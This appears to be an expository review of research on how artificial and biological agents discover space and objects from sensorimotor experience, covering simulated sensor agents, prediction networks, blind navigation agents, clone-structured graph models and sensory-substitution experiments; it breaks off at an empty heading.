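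A sensor slides along a rail with two lamps on it. It gives three readings: the distance to lamp 1, the distance to lamp 2 and the setting of its own dimmer. If the sensor moves one step to the right, the readings change by (−1, −1, 0), and if it turns up its dimmer, they change by (0, 0, 1). The agent can therefore produce two independent kinds of change. If the agent holds still while the lamps move, lamp 1 can produce (1, 0, 0) and lamp 2 can produce (0, 1, 0), which again makes two. Taken together, the four changes span only three dimensions, because (−1, −1, 0) can come about in two ways: the sensor moves one step to the right, or both lamps move one step to the left. The size of the overlap is

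2 + 2 − 3 = 1

and this is the single dimension of the rail. The dimmer isn't part of the overlap, because no movement of the lamps has the same effect. Neither is the movement of one lamp alone, because the sensor can't imitate it.

In the paper that contains the formula S = φ(M, E), Philipona and colleagues applied the method to a simulated rat's head. Each of the rat's two eyes has 40 light-sensitive cells scattered randomly over its retina, each ear has one loudness sensor, and four whiskers on each side of the jaw measure how far an object has bent them. A random matrix mixes these 90 signals into 300 inputs. On the motor side, another random matrix turns 300 outputs into 16 parameters. Six set the position and orientation of the head, and each eye has three for gaze direction and two for the pupil and eyelid openings. The surroundings consist of nine light sources. The algorithm receives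 the 300 inputs and sends the 300 outputs, but has no information about what any of them do.

It begins by sending small random variations of one command while the lights stay still, and it records how fast each input changes. The relation between posture and input is strongly non-linear, but around a single posture the rates of change are related linearly, so the algorithm can count the independent directions among them. It finds 14. (The rat has 16 motor parameters, but opening the pupil and opening the eyelids both just let more light into the eye, so each eye loses one.) The algorithm then holds its command constant while the lights move about, and counts again. Nine lights that can each move in three dimensions give 27 independent directions. Finally, it puts the two sets of directions together. If they had nothing in common, they would span 41 dimensions. They span 35, so the overlap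 is

14 + 27 − 35 = 6

A rigid body in three-dimensional space can move in six independent ways, by shifting along three axes and turning about each of them. The algorithm has found the changes that the rat can produce by moving its whole head and that the lights can also produce by moving together as a rigid body.

The algorithm also computed motor commands that produce the six shared changes. Random commands move the rat's head, gaze and eyelids without coordination, but each of these commands moves the whole head rigidly, in an arbitrary mixture of shifting and turning. To separate shifts from turns, the algorithm would have to compare the results of making the same movements in different orders, because order generally matters for two turns but not for two shifts. Philipona and colleagues worked out the mathematics for this but did not include it in the simulation.

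Eight of the rat's own 14 dimensions lie outside the overlap and belong to the body alone: for each eye, three for its direction and one for the light that enters it. Of the 27 dimensions of the surroundings, 21 lie outside the overlap, and these are movements of the lights relative to one another. So the method partly passes the test of separating body from world, although Philipona and colleagues left open whether the body's own changes would reveal how its parts are jointed.

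### Recoded sensors, and what the method assumes

Philipona and colleagues prove that coincidences between readings survive any change of code. The dimension counts also survive if the recoding is smooth and invertible. For small changes around one reading, such a recoding acts as an invertible linear map, which can stretch and turn the set of possible changes but can't merge two independent directions or split one into two. After the recoding, the changes caused by the rat still span 14 dimensions and those caused by the lights still span 27. Any change that was in both sets is still in both, so their overlap still has six dimensions.

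This bears on the test of surviving a change of sensors. If someone rewired the rat's inputs, the algorithm could reach the same answer by repeating only part of the procedure, because its six rigid movements are motor commands that move the head rigidly whatever the sensors are. Only the sensory changes it had stored would become useless. New motors would instead make the stored motor commands useless and leave the sensory changes usable.

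The method relies on several assumptions. The sensors must be rich enough that every movement of the lights changes the input while the body is still. The input must depend smoothly on the current command and surroundings, and in the simulation it does so without delay. The agent also needs one period in which it moves while its surroundings stay still, and another in which the surroundings move while it stays still. Philipona and colleagues arranged both for their rat. An agent whose surroundings never stopped moving could not separately collect the input changes caused by its own movement in this way.

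They also designed the procedure that finds the overlap. Their result therefore shows that an agent's stream contains the structure of space and that an algorithm can extract it without knowing the sensors. It does not show whether an agent trained for another purpose, such as predicting its next observation, would also extract that structure.

### Spaces that are incomplete or not spatial

*Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2016) moves from the number of dimensions to the idea of displacement. Its simulated agent has a square body with a small retina that slides around inside it. Nine receptors on the retina measure light, and eight sensors in the body register the retina's position in a distorted form. The agent scans its surroundings by moving the retina everywhere it can go, then jumps to a new place and scans again. For each jump, it lists the pairs of retina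 positions, one before the jump and one after, that give the same light readings.

These lists depend only on the displacement, not on where the jump starts or what the agent is looking at, because a rigid displacement moves everything by the same amount. Terekhov and O'Regan had the agent learn 8,281 such lists in surroundings of 200 random lights. It could then use a single list to account for the same displacement of a circle, a square, a triangle and a star. When they stretched the surroundings as well as shifting them, the lists contained less than 3% as many pairs and varied with the surroundings, so an agent could easily discard them.

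The agent can also chain lists. After a journey in two, three or four legs, the combined list should match the list for a direct jump to the same place, and the agent uses this match to recognise that it has reached the same relative position by a different route. This is a version of the test of whether an agent assigns one state to many histories. As with the rat, though, the designers supplied the method of matching and chaining.

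Terekhov and O'Regan then describe an agent that lives in a world of sound. It has a single hair cell, which vibrates most strongly at one pitch, and it can change that pitch by adjusting the cell's stiffness. Its surroundings are a continuous note or chord, which sometimes moves up or down as a whole by some interval. The agent can cancel this change by retuning its cell, so it can build the same kind of lists as the agent with the retina. It ends up with displacements, relative positions and an unchanging medium, which is the musical scale. Strawson imagined a similar listener, who used pitches as places.

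Terekhov and O'Regan call this a false notion of space, and suggest that physical space might not exist either. The example does show that compensable changes don't guarantee physical space. But the agent isn't mistaken about its world, because the pitches do form a line and the chords do move along it. It only lacks a way to know that physicists would describe this line as frequency instead of distance.

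What an agent counts as space also depends on what it can do. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering space*, point out that an agent that can move only in a plane can't cancel an object's movement towards or away from that plane. It would treat the movement as a change of state, like a change of colour, and its space would have two dimensions. An agent can also find too many dimensions. If it can adjust its sensors' sensitivity, it can cancel a change in the overall brightness of its surroundings, so brightness becomes an extra dimension of its space. By the same reasoning, if the nine lights around the simulated rat could also have brightened and dimmed together, the rat could have compensated with its pupils, and the count would have been seven. Laflaquière and colleagues consider such a space incorrect from the outside but well adapted to the agent. Poincaré's criterion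 therefore identifies the changes in the world that the agent can cancel, and these coincide with movements in space only if the agent has the right abilities.

### A network that learns space by predicting

The simulation in *Discovering space* uses the known geometry of its agent, a robot arm, to find the movements that cancel each displacement. A naive agent would not know its own geometry. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019) did not rely on this knowledge. They trained a neural network to predict sensory input and then checked whether it had also learned the structure of space.

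The network's encoder turns a motor state, such as the angles of an arm's joints, into a code of three numbers. Its predictor estimates the next sensory state from the present sensory state and the codes for the present and next motor states. The same encoder produces both codes. Training reduces the squared prediction error, and the objective has no term for space or for any particular arrangement of the codes. Each network learns from 150,000 recorded transitions.

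Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz used two simulated worlds. The first is a grid of ten by ten cells that wraps round at the edges. In each cell, a sensor reads four numbers, which vary smoothly from cell to cell. The sensor can reach a square of five by five cells around the agent's base, and three motor numbers control it. One of these has no effect, and the other two determine the sensor's position through a non-linear formula. As a result, many different motor states put the sensor in the same cell. The second world is a room seven units wide, containing 16 simple objects at roughly regular intervals. A three-segment arm moves a camera in a horizontal plane without turning it. The camera produces 16 by 16 colour pixels, which the network receives as a plain list of 768 numbers.

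Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz compared three ways of collecting the data. In the first, the surroundings jump to a new position between the two sensory readings of every transition. In the second, they never move. In the third, they stay still during each transition and jump before the next. The researchers trained 50 networks for each condition in each world, with new random settings each time.

To see whether the codes matched the true positions of the sensor, they defined two measures of mismatch. For the code c and the true position p of each motor state in a fixed sample, the topological mismatch is the average over all pairs i and j of

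(|ci − cj| / Cmax) × exp(−50 |pi − pj| / Pmax)

where Cmax and Pmax are the largest distances between any two codes and any two positions. The exponential makes only close neighbours count: a pair of positions a tenth of the maximum distance apart already has a weight of less than 1%. The measure is therefore high when the network gives very different codes to positions that are almost the same. The metric mismatch compares distances. It first fits the codes to the true positions as well as a linear formula allows, giving fitted codes c′, and then takes the average over all pairs of

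| |c′i − c′j| − |pi − pj| | / Pmax

It is zero when the fitted codes reproduce every distance exactly.

The grid-world results matched the theory's predictions. When the surroundings jumped in the middle of each transition, the network could at best predict the average sensory state, and its codes had no consistent arrangement. When the surroundings never moved, the codes had the right topology, with motor states that put the sensor in the same cell receiving the same code and neighbouring cells having neighbouring codes, but the distances between codes were uneven. When the surroundings moved between transitions, the metric mismatch also became very low, and the fitted codes lined up with the true grid.

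The topology depends on the surroundings staying still during a transition, because otherwise the present reading doesn't help predict the next one. In a still room, arm postures that put the camera in the same place produce the same picture, and nearby places produce similar pictures. A network that encodes these postures similarly can apply what it learns about one to the other. If the room moves suddenly before the second reading, these relations disappear from the data.

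Even spacing requires the surroundings to move between transitions, and an invented example shows why. Suppose the camera sees a red chair from position 2 and a blue one from position 3. In a room that never moves, the network only has to learn which picture goes with which code, and it can do this however unevenly the codes are spaced. Now suppose the whole room shifts by four units, so that the red chair appears from position 6 and the blue one from position 7. The same change of picture now goes with a different pair of motor states. If the codes for 6 and 7 are as far apart as those for 2 and 3, the predictor can use one rule for both cases. With uneven spacing it needs a separate rule for each part of the room. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz express the underlying fact as

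g(p, E + d) = g(p − d, E)

where g gives the sensory state for a sensor position p and surroundings E, and d is a displacement. Moving the room one way has the same effect on the senses as moving the sensor the other way, which is Poincaré's principle again.

Both measures have limits. In the grid world, even adjacent cells are more than a sixth of the maximum distance apart, so the exponential in the topological measure gives them almost no weight, and the measure tests little more than whether motor states for the same cell share a code. The evidence that neighbouring cells also have neighbouring codes comes from the metric measure and from plots of the codes. The metric measure ignores any distortion that a linear formula can undo, including a stretch along one direction or a skew. A network that turned every square into a leaning parallelogram would still get a perfect score. This is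 reasonable, because the network can't compare lengths in different directions when its surroundings only shift and never turn. The agent has learned that steps in a given direction are equal, but not all of Euclidean geometry.

The arm gave broadly similar results. One difference was that the codes partly matched the layout of space even when the room jumped in the middle of each transition. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz attribute this to the walls. When the arm is stretched to the right, its camera never sees what it would see at the far left of the room. Each posture therefore has its own range of possible pictures, and these ranges change gradually from one position to the next, so the network can learn a rough layout from the average picture at each posture. The grid world has no edges, so every posture is eventually paired with every cell and the averages are all the same.

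The other difference appeared when the room never moved. Some rooms looked much the same from two distant places, and the network could give both places the same code, which distorted its map. When the room moved between transitions, these resemblances did no harm, because places that look alike with the room in one position usually look different with it in another. Similarly, the robot in the painted corridor could tell matching cells apart only after somebody had repainted one of them.

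The results held when the code had 25 numbers instead of three, and when Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz gave the agents six motors. They also held in the room, though the networks never predicted the camera's pictures perfectly. This is better evidence about trained agents than the simulated rat provides, since the network had no instruction to look for displacements. But the agent's experience was unusually well organised, because it tried motor states at random and the experimenters decided when the surroundings moved. They did not test how well the networks predicted in new situations, so the experiment does not show whether a network could use its map for anything else.

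The encoder receives only the motor state, so its code can represent where the sensor is relative to the agent's base, but not anything in the room. The predictor can get information about the room only from the present picture, and Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz did not examine what it does with that information. They name the positions of external objects as an important next step. Philipona and colleagues likewise described the extraction of objects as their ultimate goal.

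Godon, Argentieri and Gas (2020), in *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction*, removed another restriction by letting the agent move around. The same posture then gives different readings in different places, so a motor state no longer has a fixed position to represent. They work instead with actions that change the agent's posture and place, and prove that these actions combine with the same structure as the agent's sensory predictions. An agent could therefore discover from its predictions alone that one action undoes another. The proof requires every action to be reversible, so it excludes, for example, jumping off a ledge the agent can't climb back onto.

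### From space to objects

Objects are harder to find than space because they usually move one at a time. If a cup slides across a table, an agent that moves to keep the cup in the same place in its view makes the table and the walls shift instead, so no movement cancels the whole change. Laflaquière and colleagues suggest that the agent could look for cancellable changes in only part of its sensory input, but did not try this. For the rat, the movements of single lights were among the 21 dimensions that the head could not imitate, and the algorithm did nothing further with them.

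*Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience* (Laflaquière and Hemion, 2016) instead defines an object by what it lets the agent predict. An object is a set of sensory states linked by movements, where each movement leads from one state to another with high probability, wherever the object is. Someone who sees the cap of a bottle can predict that looking a little lower will reveal the label, whichever shelf the bottle is on. Laflaquière and Hemion tested this definition in a one-dimensional world of 150 elements, with an object 40 elements long. After 350 changes of scene, the agent had isolated a network of seven sensory states that belonged to the object.

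Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière (2018), in *Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures*, extended the idea to two dimensions. Their agent moved a 3-by-3-pixel window over a random 20-by-20 pattern. Two patches kept their internal arrangement as they moved, while the rest of the pattern occasionally changed at random. The agent could not tell a patch from the background by any single view. Over 30 million steps, it recorded how often each movement led from one view to another, and an algorithm grouped the views that predicted one another well. The algorithm found three groups, one for each patch and one for the background. From a view of one corner of a patch, the agent could predict the whole patch. When Le Hir and colleagues left the movements out of the record, the groups disappeared, which supports the claim in sensorimotor theory that perceiving objects depends on knowing one's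 own actions.

The agent finds only one object when the two patches are identical, because it has no memory and no notion of where it is looking. It also finds only one when the patches are different but always move together. It can't separate five or more patches, which keep covering one another up. Le Hir and colleagues call what the agent finds "proto-objects", and this cautious term is justified because the agent has learned kinds of pattern but has no state for a particular object in a particular place. Without such a state, it could not pass the test of keeping track of what is out of view.

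Later work has made progress with objects mostly by giving the agent some of the structure that a naive agent would have to discover. A system called Monty learns objects by moving a sensor over them, in line with *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, and stores what it senses at each location. But it stores these observations in explicit coordinate systems, according to *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), so its designers have supplied space in advance. In the *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) experiments, Monty receives depth as well as colour, and it learns each object under supervision from 14 orientations.

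*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) deals with scenes of several objects. Its full model has a separate slot for each object and a built-in rule for how rigid movements change the slot's contents, so it can treat each object's movements independently, which the rat's algorithm could not do. The movements are no longer independent when the objects affect one another. If one object makes its neighbour turn, moving just one of them changes what happens next, and only moving the whole scene leaves the physics unchanged. The model is given the division into objects, so it does not answer the question that Philipona and colleagues left open.

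*A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) stays closer to the naive agent. It models experiments in which babies discover that their own movements move a mobile, and treats detecting such effects as a step from learning about one's body to controlling external objects. But a baby could learn this relation without knowing where the mobile is. The model in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) even encodes the same object differently depending on what the agent controls.

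Other recent studies have examined how less artificial agents learn about space. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025), a network that learns to predict its own motion develops units that respond at regularly spaced locations, much like grid cells in mammals' brains, and these units improve its predictions of what it will see. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) trained an agent without a prediction objective, using only occasional rewards for solving mazes, and it found nearly optimal paths through mazes it had never seen.

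## Blind navigation agents with maps in their memory

The naive agents in the sensorimotor experiments had to discover space itself. A navigation agent often has a sensor that reports how far it has moved, so it only has to learn where the walls are. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents with such a sensor but no sight, hearing or touch. To find its way through an unfamiliar house, an agent would have to rely on its memory of where it had been and what had stopped it.

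### Finding a way without sight

In each episode, the agent starts in a simulated house and receives the coordinates of a goal, such as five metres north and two metres west of its starting point. It can move forward by 25 centimetres, turn left or right by ten degrees, or stop. A sensor reports the agent's exact position and heading relative to the start. The agent's only other inputs are its previous action and a signal that the goal is very close. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal within 2,000 steps.

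The agent is an LSTM, a standard recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. The memory consists of 3,072 numbers, and no part of it is designed to hold a map. During training, the agent earned reward for shortening the walking distance to the goal and for reaching it. Wijmans and colleagues trained it for about two billion steps in 483 replicas of real buildings, then tested it in 18 others, where it received no reward.

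The blind agent reached the goal in 95.1% of the test episodes, with a path efficiency of 62.9%. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, with failures counted as zero. A rule-based navigator that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits had a path efficiency of only 46%, even with an oracle choosing left or right at each wall. An agent with a depth camera had a path efficiency of 83%.

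The blind agent spends most of its time close to walls, although its reward favours quick routes. Wijmans and colleagues think it does this because it can find things only by bumping into them. When they trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, the agents memorised nearly perfect routes and did not follow walls, but failed every episode in a new house.

The agent has no collision sensor either, but it can detect a collision when it moves forward and its position doesn't change as usual. A linear probe on the agent's memory identified whether the last action had ended in a collision with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96%. The values of these ten numbers formed four clusters: one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward steps and two for turns. The agent is using a sensorimotor contingency, since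 it has learned what normally follows a forward step and registers the exceptions. This also partly separates body from world, because the same command leaves a different trace in memory when a wall blocks the agent. But detecting a collision only requires comparing two successive positions, so the agent could detect every collision without remembering where any wall was.

Other evidence shows that the agent relies on a much longer past. Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt its memory at each step from only the most recent observations. With one observation, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps, during which it travels 89 metres on average. Agents trained with memory limited to 256 steps also did worse than the unrestricted agent.

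### A successor inherits the memory

To find out what this long memory contains, Wijmans and colleagues adapted an experiment on chimpanzees. In 1973, Emil Menzel had a chimpanzee carried around an enclosure and shown where food was hidden. When released, it collected the food by a shorter route than the one it had been shown. In the agent version, one blind agent travels from a start to a goal. A second agent with the same design then starts from the same place with the first agent's final memory and has to reach the same goal.

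The successor's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. This gap exaggerates the value of the memory because the successor attempted only the episodes that the first agent had completed. Leaving out the failures would by itself raise the first agent's score to about 66%. A fairer comparison is with successors that started with an empty memory or with a memory that an untrained network had built up along the same route. Successors given the trained agent's memory scored 13 points higher than either group.

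The memory was equally useful for the journey back from the goal to the start, whereas a simple list of the moves made on the way out would not be. The successor also cut out most of the loops in the first agent's route and rarely followed walls. Wijmans and colleagues report that it took shortcuts through places the first agent had never visited, but these stayed close to the first agent's route. In episodes where the first agent had taken a worse route than average, the successor was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of that route on the way out and 0.55 metres on the way back. That is one or two steps, so the successor was probably cutting corners more often than crossing unexplored rooms.

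This test is better evidence of a map than a probe's score, because the inherited information helps an agent navigate. However, Wijmans and colleagues trained the successor to navigate with inherited memories, so it could learn to read them, much as a probe does. The result therefore shows only that the memory contains usable information about the house. The experiment with shortened memories shows that the first agent needs its own long memory, but not which information in it matters. It would be odd if the first agent had learned to store such useful information about the house without using it, but neither experiment rules this out.

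### What the agent was given and what it forgets

The agent's sensor gives it noiseless coordinates in metres, in a frame that stays fixed as the agent turns, so it didn't have to work out its own displacement. This is most of what Philipona's simulated rat and Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's networks had to extract from unlabelled signals. The blind agent learned by itself only which parts of an already measured space were open.

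In one experiment, Wijmans and colleagues removed the successor's sensor, leaving it with only the inherited memory and its own last action. After training with some extra reward for facing the right way, it often completed journeys of up to five metres. The first agent had still used the sensor to build the memory. *Self-motion as a structural prior* (2025) gives an idea of how much this kind of information helps. It added a running estimate of position, based on the agent's own movements, to a network that learns by prediction. The network's maps became more accurate, including where many places looked alike.

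Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering everything within 2.5 metres of its route. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area covered by the two together. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network. Some of the detail comes from the decoder, which had learned what houses are usually like. If the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder tended to draw a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The higher score after training shows that training put information about the layout into the memory, but it doesn't show that the agent uses that information.

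The memory is also selective. Another set of decoders estimated where the agent had been earlier in the episode. For positions 100 steps back, their average error was about a metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given the memory of an unrelated journey. The estimates were worse for detours, in which the agent had wandered off and come back to roughly the same spot. Of the 216 episodes that Wijmans and colleagues labelled by hand, 62% contained at least one detour, and detours lasted 101 steps on average.

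Forgetting a detour partly explains the successor's shorter routes. It also means that an agent that explored a dead end can finish with much the same memory as one that walked past it. That difference doesn't matter for reaching this goal, but if the next goal were in the dead end, the agent would have lost information it needed. Wijmans and colleagues tested the memory only on journeys between the original start and goal, so we learn little from the result about whether the agent could use its knowledge to reach new goals in the same house. Its memory is closer to a rough map of a useful route and its surroundings than to a full map of the building.

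Agents that can see may store even less. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera, the trained agent's memory did slightly worse than an untrained network's on the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but better on a measure that gives open and blocked areas equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%). They suggest that the blind agent had to build a map because it had no easier solution, whereas an agent that sees can fill in the details by looking. O'Regan and Noë, who argue that perceivers use the world as an outside memory, would expect a sighted agent to store less.

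Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, found that agents that could see held information about reachable locations, and that switching off single units greatly changed the agents' behaviour. But an agent could often tell from its current image which nearby locations were reachable. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) reports that an LSTM agent with rich visual input behaved more as if it were searching for the goal by sight.

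### When different places look the same

Without a position sensor, an agent has to infer where it is from what it observes, and the same observation may occur in many places. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model for this situation. It keeps several copies, or "clones", of each observation and learns to use different copies in different contexts.

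A small invented corridor shows how this can recover a layout. It has five cells in a row, coloured red, grey, blue, grey and green, and the agent can step left or right. If the agent has a single state for grey, it can't predict what a step to the right will bring, because sometimes it sees blue and sometimes green. The preceding step removes the uncertainty:

| How the agent arrived at grey | One step left shows | One step right shows | Copy |
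|---|---|---|---|
| right from red | red | blue | grey-1 |
| left from blue | red | blue | grey-1 |
| right from blue | blue | green | grey-2 |
| left from green | blue | green | grey-2 |

There are four ways of arriving but only two sets of consequences, so two copies are enough. The agent splits grey where the futures differ and merges the arrivals that have the same future. If it then records which state follows which, it gets

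red – grey-1 – blue – grey-2 – green

and this is the corridor. The agent had no coordinates, and "left" and "right" could have been arbitrary numbers.

In the full model, the agent doesn't know in advance which copy it is in. The probability of a recorded sequence of observations x and actions a is

P(x1, …, xN, a1, …, aN−1) = Σ P(z1) × Π P(zn+1, an | zn)

where each z is one of the copies of the observation made at that step, the product runs over the steps, and the sum covers every possible choice of copies. Training alternates between two calculations. It first estimates which copy the agent was probably in at each step, using what came later as well as what came before. It then uses these estimates to recount how often each action led from one copy to another. The number of copies is limited from the start, which pushes the model to merge contexts where it can.

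George and colleagues tested the model on a room with 48 places and only four colours. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, it recovered the room's layout, though with a few redundant copies. It also learned a room of six by eight places that looked the same everywhere except near the walls. In a similar room of nine by eleven, it could not distinguish some places in the middle. Without a record of the actions, it recovered only part of the layout.

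The model could use these layouts for routes it had never taken. After separate walks through two overlapping rooms, it joined the rooms into one map and could plan a route from any place in one to any place in the other. It also distinguished the overlap from a patch in the first room that looked exactly the same.

Another experiment comes close to testing whether what an agent has learned survives a change of sensors. George and colleagues moved the agent to a room with the same layout but different observations. They kept what the model had learned about how places connect and let it relearn only what each place looked like. After walking along part of the new room's edge, the agent planned the shortest way back through places it had not visited, and it found another route when the first was blocked. However, the researchers chose which part of what the model had learned to keep, and they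 made sure that the layout was the same.

### Space as a by-product of sequence learning

Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022) used this model to argue, in *Space is a latent sequence*, that animals and people must construct space from sequences of sensations and movements because they have no sense that detects their location. On their view, a mental map is a by-product of learning to distinguish the contexts in which the same sensation occurs.

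Their main evidence concerns place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are most active when an animal is in a particular spot. Experimenters find that spot by plotting the neuron's activity on a floor plan. Raju and colleagues point out that the animal has no such plan, and that the neuron may be responding to a sequence of experiences that normally occurs only there. They trained the model in a small square room and then tested it in a longer one. Some copies that had been active in one place were now active in two, one at the original distance from one end wall and the other at the original distance from the opposite wall. Recordings from rats show the same effect. The model also learned a track that the agent had to circle three times to get a reward, and it used different copies for the same spot on different laps. These copies represent both the place and the lap number, which the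 agent needs to predict the reward.

The model had more trouble with two identical rooms joined by a corridor, where it used the same copies for both rooms. Raju and colleagues say this happens because contexts that stay the same for many steps are hard to separate. Longer training can partly solve this problem, but no amount of training could help a robot tell the four-cell ring from the eight-cell one.

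These results support the claim in a limited form. They show that a learner with no position sensor can recover which places adjoin which, whether it moves by turns and forward steps or in fixed directions. But it recovers only a network of connections, with no measure of distance except the number of steps. "Sequence" also has to include the agent's actions, because the layout was incomplete without them. This favours the sensorimotor theory over the idea that any sequence of sensations would be enough. The model's design also helps, because its fixed stock of separate states, each tied to one observation, suits a layout made of separate places.

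More recent versions have removed some of these restrictions. The 2021 model needed ready-made symbols such as colours, but *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) trains the model on images by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. In one test, a room of sixteen cells contained only four different digits, and every visit to a cell showed a new handwritten example of its digit. Across four environments, the learned states matched a single place 95% to 100% of the time. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026), an agent uses a clone-structured model to map 105 locations that have only six tile colours between them.

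### Do ordinary networks form the same maps?

A general-purpose network has no built-in copies and may predict just as well without forming such distinct states. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (Sun, Winnubst and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with recordings of thousands of neurons in each of 11 mice. The mice ran along two virtual tracks that looked the same apart from one cue, which showed where they would find water. At first, the neurons responded similarly to stretches that looked alike. Over days of training, the responses to most of these stretches became almost entirely separate. Of the models tested, only the clone-structured one reproduced both the final pattern and the order in which the responses separated.

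LSTMs and transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) learned to predict the next observation accurately, but their activity in the look-alike stretches remained highly correlated. They could still have told the stretches apart because, as Sun and colleagues explain, a network only has to separate them in the few directions of its activity that determine its output. Comparing whole latent states could therefore miss the distinction. But accurate predictions don't guarantee a good map, as a transformer trained on taxi routes later showed.

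Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked for maps in a transformer's behaviour. They trained it on many five-by-five grids, each with new random codes for its cells and a new reward location. The transformer received a record of another agent's exploration and had to choose the best action from a given cell. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the reward, the transformer took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, often through cells missing from the record. Random choices would have produced a shortcut in 2% of tests.

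All the grids had the same layout, so the transformer could have learned their geometry during training. In a new grid, it only had to work out which code belonged to which cell. This is still an achievement, and it resembles the way George and colleagues' model learned a redecorated room. Fang and Rajan found that the transformer chose its actions by combining partial calculations it had stored along with its memories of the exploration. It did not simulate routes step by step or rely on standard learned values. An agent can therefore take shortcuts without searching a map for the best path.

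Jin and Jia came closer to showing that an agent uses its own spatial memory. Their maze agent sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it and keeps its memory when it returns to the start after each success. It normally needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route, but only about 50 when they inserted the internal state that went with the best route. It still needed only about 50 when they randomised all of that state except the parts that correlated most strongly with the shape of the agent's paths. When they randomised those parts instead, the advantage disappeared.

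Jin and Jia changed the memory of the agent they were studying, whereas Wijmans and colleagues had to train a second agent to read the first one's memory. But Jin and Jia chose what to change by comparing the agent's activity with pictures of its paths, not with the positions of the walls, so the inserted state may have contained a good route but no map. They could have tested this by blocking the route or moving the goal after inserting the state, then checking whether the agent still had an advantage.

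Engineers who need reliable navigation don't have to know whether agents learn maps on their own, because they can supply one. *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) describes a navigation system that gives its agent an explicit map of open and blocked space, along with stored notes about particular places.

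## Agents whose senses are rearranged

One of the six tests changes the agent's sensors, because an agent may have a map that it can use only through the sensors it learned with. If the agent soon works out what its new signals mean, it has mastered apparatus-related contingencies. It has shown object-related knowledge only if it can still use what it knew about particular things before the change. Psychologists have rearranged people's senses in several ways, and O'Regan and Noë rely heavily on the results.

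### Feeling what a camera sees

In the 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita and his collaborators built a device that turns a camera's picture into touch. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes a dental chair with 400 vibrators in its back, in a 20-by-20 grid. Each one vibrated when its part of the camera's view was bright. The camera stood on a tripod, and the person in the chair could aim it. White and colleagues tested 30 blind people, 25 of them blind from birth, and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people.

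One task was to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With a fixed camera and no correction, people were still close to chance after 60 trials. With correction, they reached 60% accuracy after 54 trials. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they made no mistakes in the last 18 of 54 trials and answered within a second. They reported feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it. O'Regan and Noë count this as direct support for their theory.

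The support is limited, because experienced blind users could judge whether stripes were vertical or horizontal almost perfectly while hardly moving the camera. But they needed to move it to judge which edge of a tilted checkerboard was farther away, and they were then right 83% of the time, compared with 97% for sighted people looking at the same slides.

Seven people who had been blind from birth practised for over 40 hours each, partly on a set of about 25 everyday things such as a telephone and a coffee cup. They sometimes needed 15 minutes to identify a new object, but often only ten seconds by its fifth appearance, so they had learned how that object felt through the device. They also got faster at identifying new objects, which probably reflects growing mastery of the device, since familiarity with a particular object can't explain it.

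Users could also confuse the two kinds of contingency. When someone suddenly turned the camera's zoom lever, some users ducked because they mistook the change in the apparatus for an approaching object. According to O'Regan and Noë, one man threw his head back and raised his arms in front of him, although the vibrators were behind him.

Trained users could move the vibrators from the back to the forehead and carry on without difficulty, so their knowledge was evidently not tied to one patch of skin. This is the most relevant finding for the sensor test, but O'Regan and Noë give no scores, and the change was mild because the camera and the arrangement of the picture stayed the same.

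Charles Lenay reduced the device to a single light sensor worn on the forefinger, which triggers a beep or a vibration when it points straight at a lamp. Users soon stop noticing the signal and sense something in front of them, even at moments when the device is silent. O'Regan and Noë give the law that such a user could exploit, for a sensor on the forearm and a lamp straight ahead at shoulder height. To keep the sensor pointing at the lamp, the joints must satisfy

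L = sin α − cos α tan(α + β)

where L is the distance to the lamp in upper-arm lengths, α is the angle between torso and upper arm, and β is the angle between upper arm and forearm. Each distance allows a different set of joint angles. The formula contains nothing about the signal, so a vibration can replace the beep without changing the law. The arm does matter: if it were twice as long, the same angles would mean a lamp twice as far away. The user therefore has to know something about the apparatus to learn anything about the lamp.

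### Is it seeing?

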